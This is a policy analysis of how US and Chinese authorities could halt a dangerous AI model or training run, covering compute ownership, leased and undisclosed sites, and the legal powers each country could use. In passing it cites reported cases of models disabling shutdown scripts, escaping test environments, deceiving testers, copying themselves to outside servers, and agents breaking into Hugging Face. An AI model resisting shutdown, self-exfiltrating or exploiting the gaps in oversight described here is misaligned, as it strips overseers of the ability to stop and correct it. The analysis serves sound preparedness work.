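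The five leading US developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 30 percent of the world's AI computing. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's AI division, formerly the separate company xAI. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

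**OpenAI** rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It reported 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, and used about half of its computing that year for research and training and the rest for serving its models. Abilene is its largest known site, but switching it off would leave much of OpenAI's capacity running. To stop OpenAI, a government would have to contact either the company's own management or at least three suppliers.

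**Anthropic** spreads its work even more widely. Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it also signed a series of deals with SpaceX in 2026. The first deal gave it capacity at both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic also uses Google-designed chips at the Lake Mariner site, which went from 42 to 210 megawatts in a single October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

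Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to chips across all these clouds. The software lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. If the government ordered only Amazon to stop, Anthropic could use it to shift some of the work to Google or SpaceX. Its engineers could probably also use it to find and end jobs everywhere if the order applied to Anthropic itself, though the prospectus doesn't describe such a function.

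Anthropic has started to arrange its own data centers under a program called Anthropic Direct, but it will not own these outright either. Its partners will find the land, power and buildings, manage the sites, and lease the computing to Anthropic, so other companies' staff will still be the ones who can turn off the power. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

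Control is much simpler at **Google**. Google DeepMind presumably works mostly on its parent company's chips, so one chief executive has authority over the developer, the cloud company and most of the data centers. The median estimate is that DeepMind uses about a third of the AI computing Google owns. The rest goes to cloud customers and to products such as search and advertising, so an order to stop everything would affect those too. Google has also rented capacity from SpaceX.

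**Meta** trains mostly on its own chips, but it has also signed deals to rent computing power from Google and CoreWeave. Outside investors will co-own its planned Hyperion site in Louisiana. Such investors appear in the ownership records, but there is no reason to think they could stop a computing job.

**SpaceX** develops models and rents machines to two of its rivals. An order to shut down Colossus 2 because of a dangerous SpaceX model might also interrupt the work of Anthropic, one of those rivals. Officials would need to know which halls or servers each company was using, which the public records don't show.

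### How many owners would have to comply?

One way to compare the two countries is to count the owners that would have to obey a shutdown order to stop about 80 percent of each country's AI computing. This counts companies rather than buildings and assumes that each owner can halt everything it owns, including machines it rents out. It doesn't measure how likely the owners are to obey.

The American-owned total depends on how many of the 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the "everyone else" row belong to American owners. If none do, the total is about 15.7 million, all owned by the seven named US companies, and the four largest own 85 percent of it. If all do, the total is about 19 million, and the five hyperscalers own 75 percent of it. Adding CoreWeave raises that share to just under 80 percent, and adding SpaceX raises it to 82 percent.

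Eighty percent of China's official June 2026 total is about 1,750 EFLOPS. To reach this, seven owners would have to average 250 EFLOPS each, which is more than the three state telecom operators have combined.

| Country | Assumption | Owners needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No unlisted chips belong to American owners | 4: Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta |
| United States | All unlisted chips belong to American owners | 7: the same four plus Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX |
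| China | The seven largest owners average 250 EFLOPS | 7 |
| China | The largest owners are each about the size of China Mobile, with 113 EFLOPS | 16 |
| China | Hundreds of local computing centers hold a large share | Dozens or more |

The American range is fairly robust, since neither count changes if Google's custom chips are put at Epoch AI's lower estimate of 3.1 million H100-equivalents instead of nearly 4 million. Growth during 2026 could matter more. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. If that continued, the number of owners needed may have risen slightly. These figures count chips by their owner's nationality, so they include chips that US companies keep abroad.

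The Chinese rows are only scenarios, though individual sites give a little guidance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei site in Wuhu at 97,000 H100-equivalents, or very roughly 97 EFLOPS, and another in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. If Huawei owns both and has a few more like them, it could be near the 250 EFLOPS mark. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, with about 213,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, provides about 32 EFLOPS, so Alibaba would need eight sites of that size to reach it. It seems unlikely that seven Chinese owners are all that large, so the true number of owners is probably higher than in the United States.

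AI computing in the United States is therefore privately owned but still concentrated in a small group of companies. Google alone owns about five times as much AI computing as Epoch AI attributes to all Chinese companies combined. If China can shut down AI computing faster than the United States, having fewer owners to contact is unlikely to be the reason.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, but they have also invested in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first. A cloud company ordered to stop a competitor's computing might comply quickly because it could use the freed chips itself, but it might resist if the order threatened its investment or rental income.

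AI computing is much less concentrated by site than by company. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's records have 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts listed, and none of the others is larger than 636 megawatts. Reaching 80 percent of the total would take at least 18 sites, and as many as 73 if the other 94 were all the same size. The records include some sites outside the United States. If the companies cooperated, a handful of calls could accomplish what might otherwise require sending people to dozens of sites.

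Most emergencies would not require stopping 80 percent of the country's AI computing, which would also shut down advertising systems, AI features in search and the work of many cloud customers. The owners of the computing become important if the developer refuses an order, has lost control of the model, or cannot say where all the copies are. The last problem is especially serious because the five leading developers were not using about 70 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and a stolen or published model could run on some of it.

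### Leased capacity and undisclosed sites

Epoch AI estimates that its site records covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing in early December 2026, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that obscure sites may never appear in the news, and that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. Some large data centers are also hard to assess. For example, one of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, but these buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, which are the main clue in satellite images.

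The records change quickly even for famous sites. Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in November 2026, behind New Carlisle. The newer figure is 300 megawatts higher and puts it first. At the end of October, Epoch AI named Meta as the probable owner and user of the chips at a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, but marked both entries as speculative. In the same revision, it cut the site's projected computing from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

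The ownership estimates cover much more of the world's computing than the site records do, but they do not show where the chips are. They count chips when the manufacturer delivers them, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Some chips never reach the buyer on record. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies.

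Leases are the biggest gap in the ownership records that officials would need for a shutdown. Developers and cloud companies often keep secret which buildings a lease covers and how much of each the developer uses. A developer could shut down every publicly known site and still have a rented cluster running elsewhere. To get a full list, officials would have to ask the developer or search the customer records of every cloud company that might be renting to it.

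## Legal texts: what Chinese authorities may order

Chinese law gives officials broad powers to halt activities in an emergency, some of which could cover an AI training run. But lawmakers wrote these powers for floods, epidemics, cyberattacks and war. As Zhang and colleagues note, the national legislature has not yet passed a law intended to regulate AI, and the main binding rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public.

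### Emergency powers in five texts

| Text | Who may give the order | What they may order, and of whom | Required finding | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (2007, revised 2024) | The government leading the response, from county level up | Anyone in the area: stop using equipment, suspend business | A sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society | Yes, if the event qualifies |
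| Cybersecurity Law (2016, amended 2025) | Government regulators; the State Council for regional network restrictions | Network operators: take measures to contain the harm | A cybersecurity incident | Probably, if there is an incident |
| Data Security Law (2021) | The regulator responsible for the industry | Organizations that handle data: emergency measures, or suspension of business after a violation | A data security incident or a violation | Only if the problem concerns data |
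| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Providers: suspend the service | A serious violation, or one the provider refuses to correct | Not if the model is never offered to the public |
| National Defense Mobilization Law (2010) | The national legislature's Standing Committee; in urgent cases, the State Council and the Central Military Commission | Whole industries: submit to state control or give up equipment | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security | Yes |

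The Emergency Response Law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. The powers to halt equipment use and business activities belong to the response phase. After an accident, the government in charge may prohibit or restrict the use of "relevant equipment and facilities" and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. After what the law calls a social security incident, such as a riot or a terrorist attack, it may also take control of the electricity supply in a particular area. These powers don't depend on who owns the equipment or whether the public can use it, so they cover a private company's training cluster.

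Classification is harder because officials would have to fit an AI emergency into one of the law's four categories: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents. That would be easy if a model had disabled a hospital's computers, but if it had only behaved alarmingly in a laboratory test, officials would have to argue that it might soon cause serious harm.

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) jointly issued the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. Zhang and colleagues take its mention of AI security as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, but AI appears there in a list of areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". An official could cite the list to justify watching for AI incidents, but it doesn't set out when to shut anything down.

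The Cybersecurity Law is more directly relevant. When a cybersecurity incident occurs, the authorities may require a network operator to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. The law defines a network as a system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information, which would include a training cluster with no outside users. It is unclear what counts as an incident. A break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face would clearly qualify, but a model that had only deceived its testers might not.

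In a major social security incident, the State Council may also approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region. These limits could isolate a data center without switching it off, though they would affect everyone else in the region.

Lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a social enterprise that follows Chinese AI policy, describes the amendment as mainly a policy signal. It created no new binding obligations for AI developers.

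The Data Security Law has a similar emergency clause for incidents involving data. The clause fits the theft of a model's weights, which are data, better than it fits a dangerous training run. Regulators can also order a company to suspend business if it neglects its data security duties.

The 2023 measures on generative AI are the most specific and narrowest of the five texts. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so regulators can block a launch as well as suspend an existing service. But the measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They would not cover a developer that kept a dangerous model for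 its own staff, so officials would have to use one of the more general laws.

The National Defense Mobilization Law allows the most drastic measures. Once the legislature's Standing Committee decides to mobilize, the state can take control of telecommunications, information networks and energy supply, and can requisition privately owned equipment. If a direct threat demands an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can start mobilizing while reporting to the Standing Committee. The law is meant for war or something close to it, but "security" is a broad term, and an AI model attacking the country's power grid could arguably count as a threat to it.

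### The emergency guide for AI services

The most detailed official instructions for an AI emergency are in *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity. Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The guidelines are dated September 15, 2025, and TC260 released them a week later.

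The guide sorts incidents into ten categories from a national standard on cybersecurity incidents. The categories include content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Zhang and colleagues add model tampering and backdoors, which are hidden ways to manipulate a model.

The guide has four grades of severity. In the December 2024 draft they were particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The grade depends partly on how important the affected services and data are and how much business is lost. Those criteria work better for a chatbot with millions of users than for an unreleased model, which has no customers and may cause no business losses until it causes serious harm.

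The company that provides the service acts first. It should prepare for incidents in advance and set up automated monitoring of what users type and what the model answers. Under the draft, the company's response team evaluates any incident it detects, activates the relevant emergency plan and acts immediately to limit the harm. Afterwards the company reviews how well it responded. These steps follow the four phases of the Emergency Response Law.

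Starting with the company makes sense because its engineers can withdraw a model faster than any official could. But it also means the people who first judge an incident's severity work for the business that would lose money from a shutdown.

The guide is a practice guideline, which ranks below a national standard, so companies are not legally required to follow it. Concordia AI notes that it doesn't explicitly address the risks of frontier models. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) calls it a content control standard in its headline, although the guide also covers cyberattacks and other risks.

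A separate national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is also only recommended. It says providers should have plans for security emergencies and test their models for 31 kinds of risk, mostly related to content, discrimination and individual rights. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, doubts in its annotated translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

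### Is there a duty to build in a shutdown function?

TC260 has since paid more attention to loss of control. It released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework jointly with the CAC, which guided the work, on September 14, 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The principles in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) include building a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control.

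The framework also describes failures that would make a shutdown order hard to carry out. It cites industry reports of models that kept working after users told them to stop, by changing or disabling their shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of test environments into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behavior poses new challenges to controllability and "interruptibility". The framework also lists the impossibility of updating or repairing every copy as a weakness of open-source models.

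Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists kill switches among the technical measures in the framework's previous version, 2.0 of September 2025. It also lists mechanisms for rolling a model back to an earlier version among the framework's guidelines for research and development. Chinese guidance on deploying AI applications also recommends planning for one-click human takeover and emergency shutdown.

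All of this is advice. *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) excerpts an interview in which Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. A company that wants to register its next model therefore has a good reason to follow the framework. But this incentive is a weaker guarantee than a legal duty, particularly for a model the company never intends to register.

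In March 2024, a group of Chinese scholars published a draft AI law that has no official status but shows what a binding rule might look like. An English translation appears in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). Unlike the 2023 measures, the draft covers developing AI as well as providing it. Its "critical AI" category includes foundation models above a certain level of computing, size or use. In a security incident, the developers of such models would have to activate an emergency plan and report promptly to the authorities.

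Article 56 of the draft says that developers and providers "may take emergency measures that interrupt operation when necessary", and requires them to resume once they have removed the risk. The article lets companies stop a model but does not require them to, and it gives officials no power to order a halt. Article 65 would let regulators seize equipment, but only if they had evidence that somebody had used it for illegal AI activities, reported this in writing to the head of their department and obtained approval. Regulators might therefore be unable to use Article 65 against a dangerous training run, because the run might be legal.

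Article 16 lets the provincial authorities appoint another company to take over a data center if serious risks arise in its operation or the operator can no longer run it. The purpose is to keep the computing running. Framework 3.0 lists the interruption of computing tasks as a security risk to AI infrastructure. Both texts treat an outage as a harm to prevent, which is the right approach for most emergencies. But an official ordering a shutdown would need to cause an outage. The takeover clause might still provide a legal way to replace an operator who refused.

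On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC, China's planning agency, said the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. According to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), developers and operators would have to strengthen risk management and disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can try new products under looser rules. The report mentions no duty to build in a shutdown function, but rules for the whole life cycle could extend to training, which would close the largest gap in the 2023 measures.

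### Who would decide

At least six kinds of authority could have a part in a shutdown decision.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the agency most likely to lead a shutdown, at least of a public model. It registers models, can suspend services, and guides the work of the standards committee TC260 on AI safety. Its officials also staff the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, so they can warn the top leadership without going through another ministry.

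MIIT, the industry ministry, regulates the telecom operators and monitors computing capacity nationwide, so it may know better than the CAC which cluster to look at. The NDRC plans the computing hubs, and its influence over energy policy would help if officials decided to cut the power. Police under the Ministry of Public Security investigate cybercrime and can enter premises. Provincial and lower governments are responsible for emergencies in their territory. Party leaders outrank all of these bodies and could settle disagreements between them.

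Several of these bodies already share responsibility for AI. The CAC and the NDRC jointly wrote the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which tell government offices how to use AI. MIIT and the office of the cyberspace commission wrote the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) with other bodies. The scholars' draft would still leave each department to supervise AI in its own field, but would add a national coordination mechanism.

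When agencies share the work, several can end up warning about the same thing. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, MIIT warned about it through its vulnerability database in February. CNCERT, the national team for responding to cyberattacks, published an alert in March, and an industry alliance issued more guidance. The warnings did not conflict, and central regulators moved quickly to restrict the agent at state-owned companies and government agencies. If the emergency had required stopping a particular cluster, someone would have had to decide which agency should make that decision.

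Suppose a Beijing company is training a model on China Telecom's machines in Inner Mongolia, and one of its engineers reports that the model has tried to copy itself to an outside server. The CAC can summon the company's managers. MIIT can contact China Telecom. The government of Inner Mongolia can restrict the use of equipment there, but has no authority over the developer's staff in Beijing. Any of the three could probably interrupt the run, but they would have to coordinate to keep it stopped, because the developer might resume training from checkpoints stored outside Inner Mongolia.

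Under the Emergency Response Law, responsibility for an event that crosses administrative boundaries passes to the next higher government that covers all the areas involved. For a run spread over data centers in Gansu and Guizhou, that would be the State Council. The State Council would have enough authority to take charge, but the case would first have to reach it.

### What speeds up a decision and what slows it down

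Chinese officials can often get a company to stop without a formal order. The Cybersecurity Law allows regulators at provincial level and above to summon a company's legal representative when they find a major security risk, and the company must then fix the problem. A company that needs regulators to approve its next model has a strong reason to suspend the current one while it disputes their demands. Formal action can be quick too. In July 2021, the CAC stopped the ride-hailing company Didi from registering new users two days after its shares began trading in New York. Two days later, it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

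Courts are unlikely to cause much delay. A company can challenge an order, but under the Administrative Litigation Law the order normally stays in force while the case proceeds. Under the Data Security Law, decisions from national security reviews of data processing are final. Courts also work under the Party's leadership, so a judge would probably not block a measure that senior leaders supported.

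These advantages apply once a senior official has decided to act. Before that, the system may be slow, because an official who halts an important company's work on weak evidence takes a personal risk, and referring the decision to a superior is safer. In January 2020, for example, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state television that as a local official he could release information about the outbreak only after receiving authorization. China's emergency management system, which assigned responsibilities in advance, was already well over a decade old.

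An AI emergency might go better than that, because the CAC is a central agency and wouldn't have to wait for a city government to report. But it might also be harder to recognize. Doctors in Wuhan could see sick patients, while the evidence about an unreleased model might be test results that experts interpret differently.

Coordination remains a problem even for routine risks. In state media coverage of Framework 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology center, said that coordinated governance needed strengthening where AI overlaps with fields such as data security and personal information. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also says that government departments are meant to concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies carry the main responsibility and need internal systems to discover, locate and deal with problems.

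China would therefore probably shut down a public model quickly, because the CAC has clear authority, knows the provider and can expect it to obey. Delay seems most likely with an unreleased model. No AI-specific rule covers it, several agencies could each claim some authority to act, and the developer may be the only one who knows there is a problem.

### Preparing before an incident

In a paper first circulated as "Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk", Zhang and colleagues argue that preparedness is the weakest part of the Chinese system. Existing rules require assessments before release and reports after incidents, but do little to make developers plan for catastrophic risks while building a model. They recommend that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which a developer names in advance the dangerous abilities it will test for and the precautions it will take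 if a model has them. Regulators could refuse to register a model whose developer has no policy.

This would help most with noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it. A developer that had agreed in advance to pause when a model could copy itself to other machines would have less to argue about when that happened. The paper compares its approach to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. A shutdown order is more like a fire escape, and for that phase the paper offers only brief suggestions, such as suspending public and internal access to a dangerous model and having computing providers cut off its hardware.

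Voluntary promises haven't filled the gap. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that cover testing and fixing security problems. At an international summit in Seoul earlier that year, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, but none has done so. Zhang and colleagues note that eight of the summit's twenty signatories had not kept the promise, so the failure isn't limited to Chinese companies.

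Official priorities may explain some of the delay. A February 2024 draft of what became GB/T 45654-2025 included a request that developers watch for models that replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The final version requires no tests for such dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Framework 3.0 treats the danger as more serious, and standards bodies are working on agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, one of their reports includes "system intervention mechanisms" and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years.

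Broad wording helps in an emergency because an official who may restrict the use of "relevant equipment and facilities" doesn't have to wait for the legislature to define a training run. But the official would still need to learn which machines to stop, who holds the checkpoints, how to keep the job from restarting and how to confirm that it hasn't restarted. None of the laws covers these steps, and the authorities have not published results from any exercise in which officials halted a training run. The scholars' draft would require regular drills, but the government could hold one without a new law.

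## Legal texts: what the US government may order

No US law gives officials a general power to stop an AI model. They must use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling exports, supplying the military and keeping the electricity on. One of these powers, export control, made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, of which only Fable 5 was open to the public. None of these powers clearly covers a model that an American company trains in the United States and does not share, and the main bill that would create a shutdown power might not cover it either.

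### Six borrowed powers

| Law | Who may act, and when | What they may order | Main weak point | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | The Commerce Department, on national security grounds | A license requirement for exports, including releases to foreign nationals | Using a model remotely may not be an export | Only by excluding foreign staff |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president, in an emergency that comes largely from abroad | A ban on transactions with a foreign element | Exempts "informational materials" | Only with a foreign link |
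| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president, for national defense | Priority for chosen contracts; allocation of materials, services and facilities | Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War | Possibly |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) (1934) | The president, after proclaiming a war or national emergency | Closure of radio stations and certain devices | A server is probably not such a device | Doubtful |
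| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) (1935) | The Energy Department, in a war or power emergency | Changes to how utilities generate and deliver electricity | Congress meant it to keep power flowing | Only as a side effect |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) | The Texas grid operator and utilities, in a severe power shortage | Disconnection of large new power users | Requires a shortage | Yes, with everything else on the site |

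### Export controls

The Commerce Department can act fastest. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement at once, without public rulemaking. BIS doesn't need a court's approval or a declared emergency to send one. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a letter to Nvidia on August 26, 2022, which immediately restricted sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

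The June letter to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It required a license to send the models abroad or to release them to foreign nationals anywhere. The requirement for foreign nationals relies on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as shipping it to that person's home country.

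Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a customer who types a question into a chatbot receives any technology in this sense, because the customer gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that the rules deal with separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas anyone can use an online model at any time.

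Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving a rival access to the model resembles transferring it. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed export rules still exempt finished programs.

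The letter had other weaknesses. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreign national. Commerce also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology, which fits somewhat better. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible overall, but noted that the House had passed a separate bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls. That bill would probably have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

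A legal-technology company sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the models and their answers are informational materials. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the court review that applies to most agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute.

Export rules are weakest against a model whose copies have already spread, because they generally exempt software that anyone can obtain. In the 1990s, courts struck down restrictions on publishing encryption code as a violation of free speech. Bullock and colleagues think the government would have a stronger case for restricting weights, since people can't read them and they only instruct a computer. Even if the government won, it could only prevent publication, because the rules give it no way to recall copies.

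Of the parts of an unreleased model, the weights fit export law best. Commerce could bar foreign employees from handling them, but American employees could continue the training run. Rozenshtein warns that this restriction might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or its nationals. The emergency must concern a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Presidents use the law mostly for sanctions, and it was the main or only basis for 65 of the first 71 emergencies they declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

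The law would work best against a foreign developer renting American computing. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. In January 2024, the Commerce Department used the same law to propose that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report deals that could let those customers train a powerful model. A president who learned of such a training run could order the cloud company to end the contract.

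The law applies poorly to an American company training a model on American chips. Officials might argue that a foreign investor's stake gives the company's property a foreign element. They would still need an emergency that came largely from abroad, and a model misbehaving in a California laboratory would not obviously qualify. The exemption for informational materials could also protect a model's answers and perhaps its weights, though Bullock and colleagues consider that question unsettled.

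### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry. The law expires unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives September 30, 2026 as the latest expiry date. The administration still treats the law as in force, presumably because Congress extended it again. On October 8, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million in funding for refineries under Title III, which is not one of the act's permanent provisions. Trump invoked the act again on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

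Title I lets the president move some contracts ahead of others and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. It does not mention stopping a dangerous product. But Bullock and colleagues suggest that a president could tell a developer to put other work ahead of a risky model, or reserve chips for companies that meet safety conditions. If the government claimed every chip in a cluster for other work, the training run there would have to stop.

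A partial precedent dates from October 1942, when the War Production Board ordered gold mines that it considered nonessential to close within 60 days. It wanted their workers and equipment for the war effort. The board relied on a wartime law with an allocation clause much like the one in the Defense Production Act. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the government didn't owe the owners compensation. However, the board was dealing with a shortage during a world war. A modern court might be less willing to accept that the government needed a developer's chips when its real aim was to stop the developer from using them.

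Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, examines the limits of the act in the context of a Pentagon contract dispute. Under the act's regulations, a company may normally refuse an order for a service it doesn't provide. Courts have also become skeptical when the executive branch claims vast powers based on vague wording, and the Supreme Court used that reasoning to strike down most of the administration's emergency tariffs. But a company that refuses an order risks criminal penalties under the act. Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. If ordered to shut down a run, the developer would therefore stop it before challenging the order in court.

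Other parts of the act could help earlier in an emergency. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies. The Biden administration used it to collect reports on large training runs and safety tests under an executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Section 708 protects competitors from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president approves, which could include an agreement to pause training. That section is permanent, so it would remain in force if the rest of the act lapsed.

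### The Steel Seizure ruling

Officials who doubted that a company would cooperate might prefer to send federal staff to take control of its data centers. President Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president had no such power. No statute authorized the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had considered allowing the government to seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. The Defense Production Act then included a procedure for taking property, but the government's lawyers had dismissed it as too slow. Congress later let that part of the act lapse.

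Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard test of presidential power. That power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it, with an uncertain zone in between. Taking over a private data center to stop a dangerous model would probably fall in the uncertain zone, since Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. A court might also count a failed shutdown bill against the president, although a bill's failure is weak evidence of what Congress wanted.

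The ruling may not prevent a fast shutdown, because the government might be able to act before the courts stop it. Truman seized the mills on April 8. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, but an appeals court let the seizure continue, and the Supreme Court ended it on June 2. The government had held the mills for 55 days without legal authority. Stopping a training run for that long would badly delay it and give officials time to investigate. But officials could not count on having that long, because a judge might block the order within days. They also could not count on a hostile developer's engineers to cooperate as the steel companies' managers did when they kept the mills running for the government.

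### Radio and electricity powers

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act, often described as an internet kill switch, lets the president shut down radio stations and some devices that emit electromagnetic radiation during a proclaimed emergency. Bullock and colleagues raise the possibility that these devices include computers and servers, but they think the government is unlikely to use the section. Servers also seem a poor fit, because the text covers only devices suitable as navigational aids at a distance of more than five miles. Congress included that limit because it was worried in 1951 about enemy bombers following American signals.

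The next subsection, 606(d), is more promising. It covers wire communications and would let the president close the facilities that connect a data center to the outside world, but only during a war or threat of war. Isolating the data center might contain an escaping model, but it would not stop a training run whose chips and data were all inside.

The Energy Department's emergency power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is much easier to invoke. The department may act without notice or a hearing when demand jumps suddenly or electricity runs short, or because of "other causes". It can order utilities to connect, generate and deliver power as it thinks best. It has mostly used the section to keep power plants running. During a winter storm in January 2026, it also let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers, which kept the computers running without power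 from the grid.

A lawyer could argue that a rogue model is one of the "other causes" and that delivering no electricity to its data center is best. That reading would reverse the purpose of the law, and an order to the utility would not stop on-site gas turbines like those at Abilene. If a model were attacking the grid itself, the department would have a stronger legal basis in section 215A of the same act, which allows orders to utilities lasting up to 15 days at a time once the president has declared a grid security emergency.

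Texas has the law that comes closest to a physical off switch. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, applies to customers who use at least 75 megawatts and connect to the grid after 2025. They must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid operator has to disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout. The grid operator can also tell large data centers to switch to their backup generators when electricity is short.

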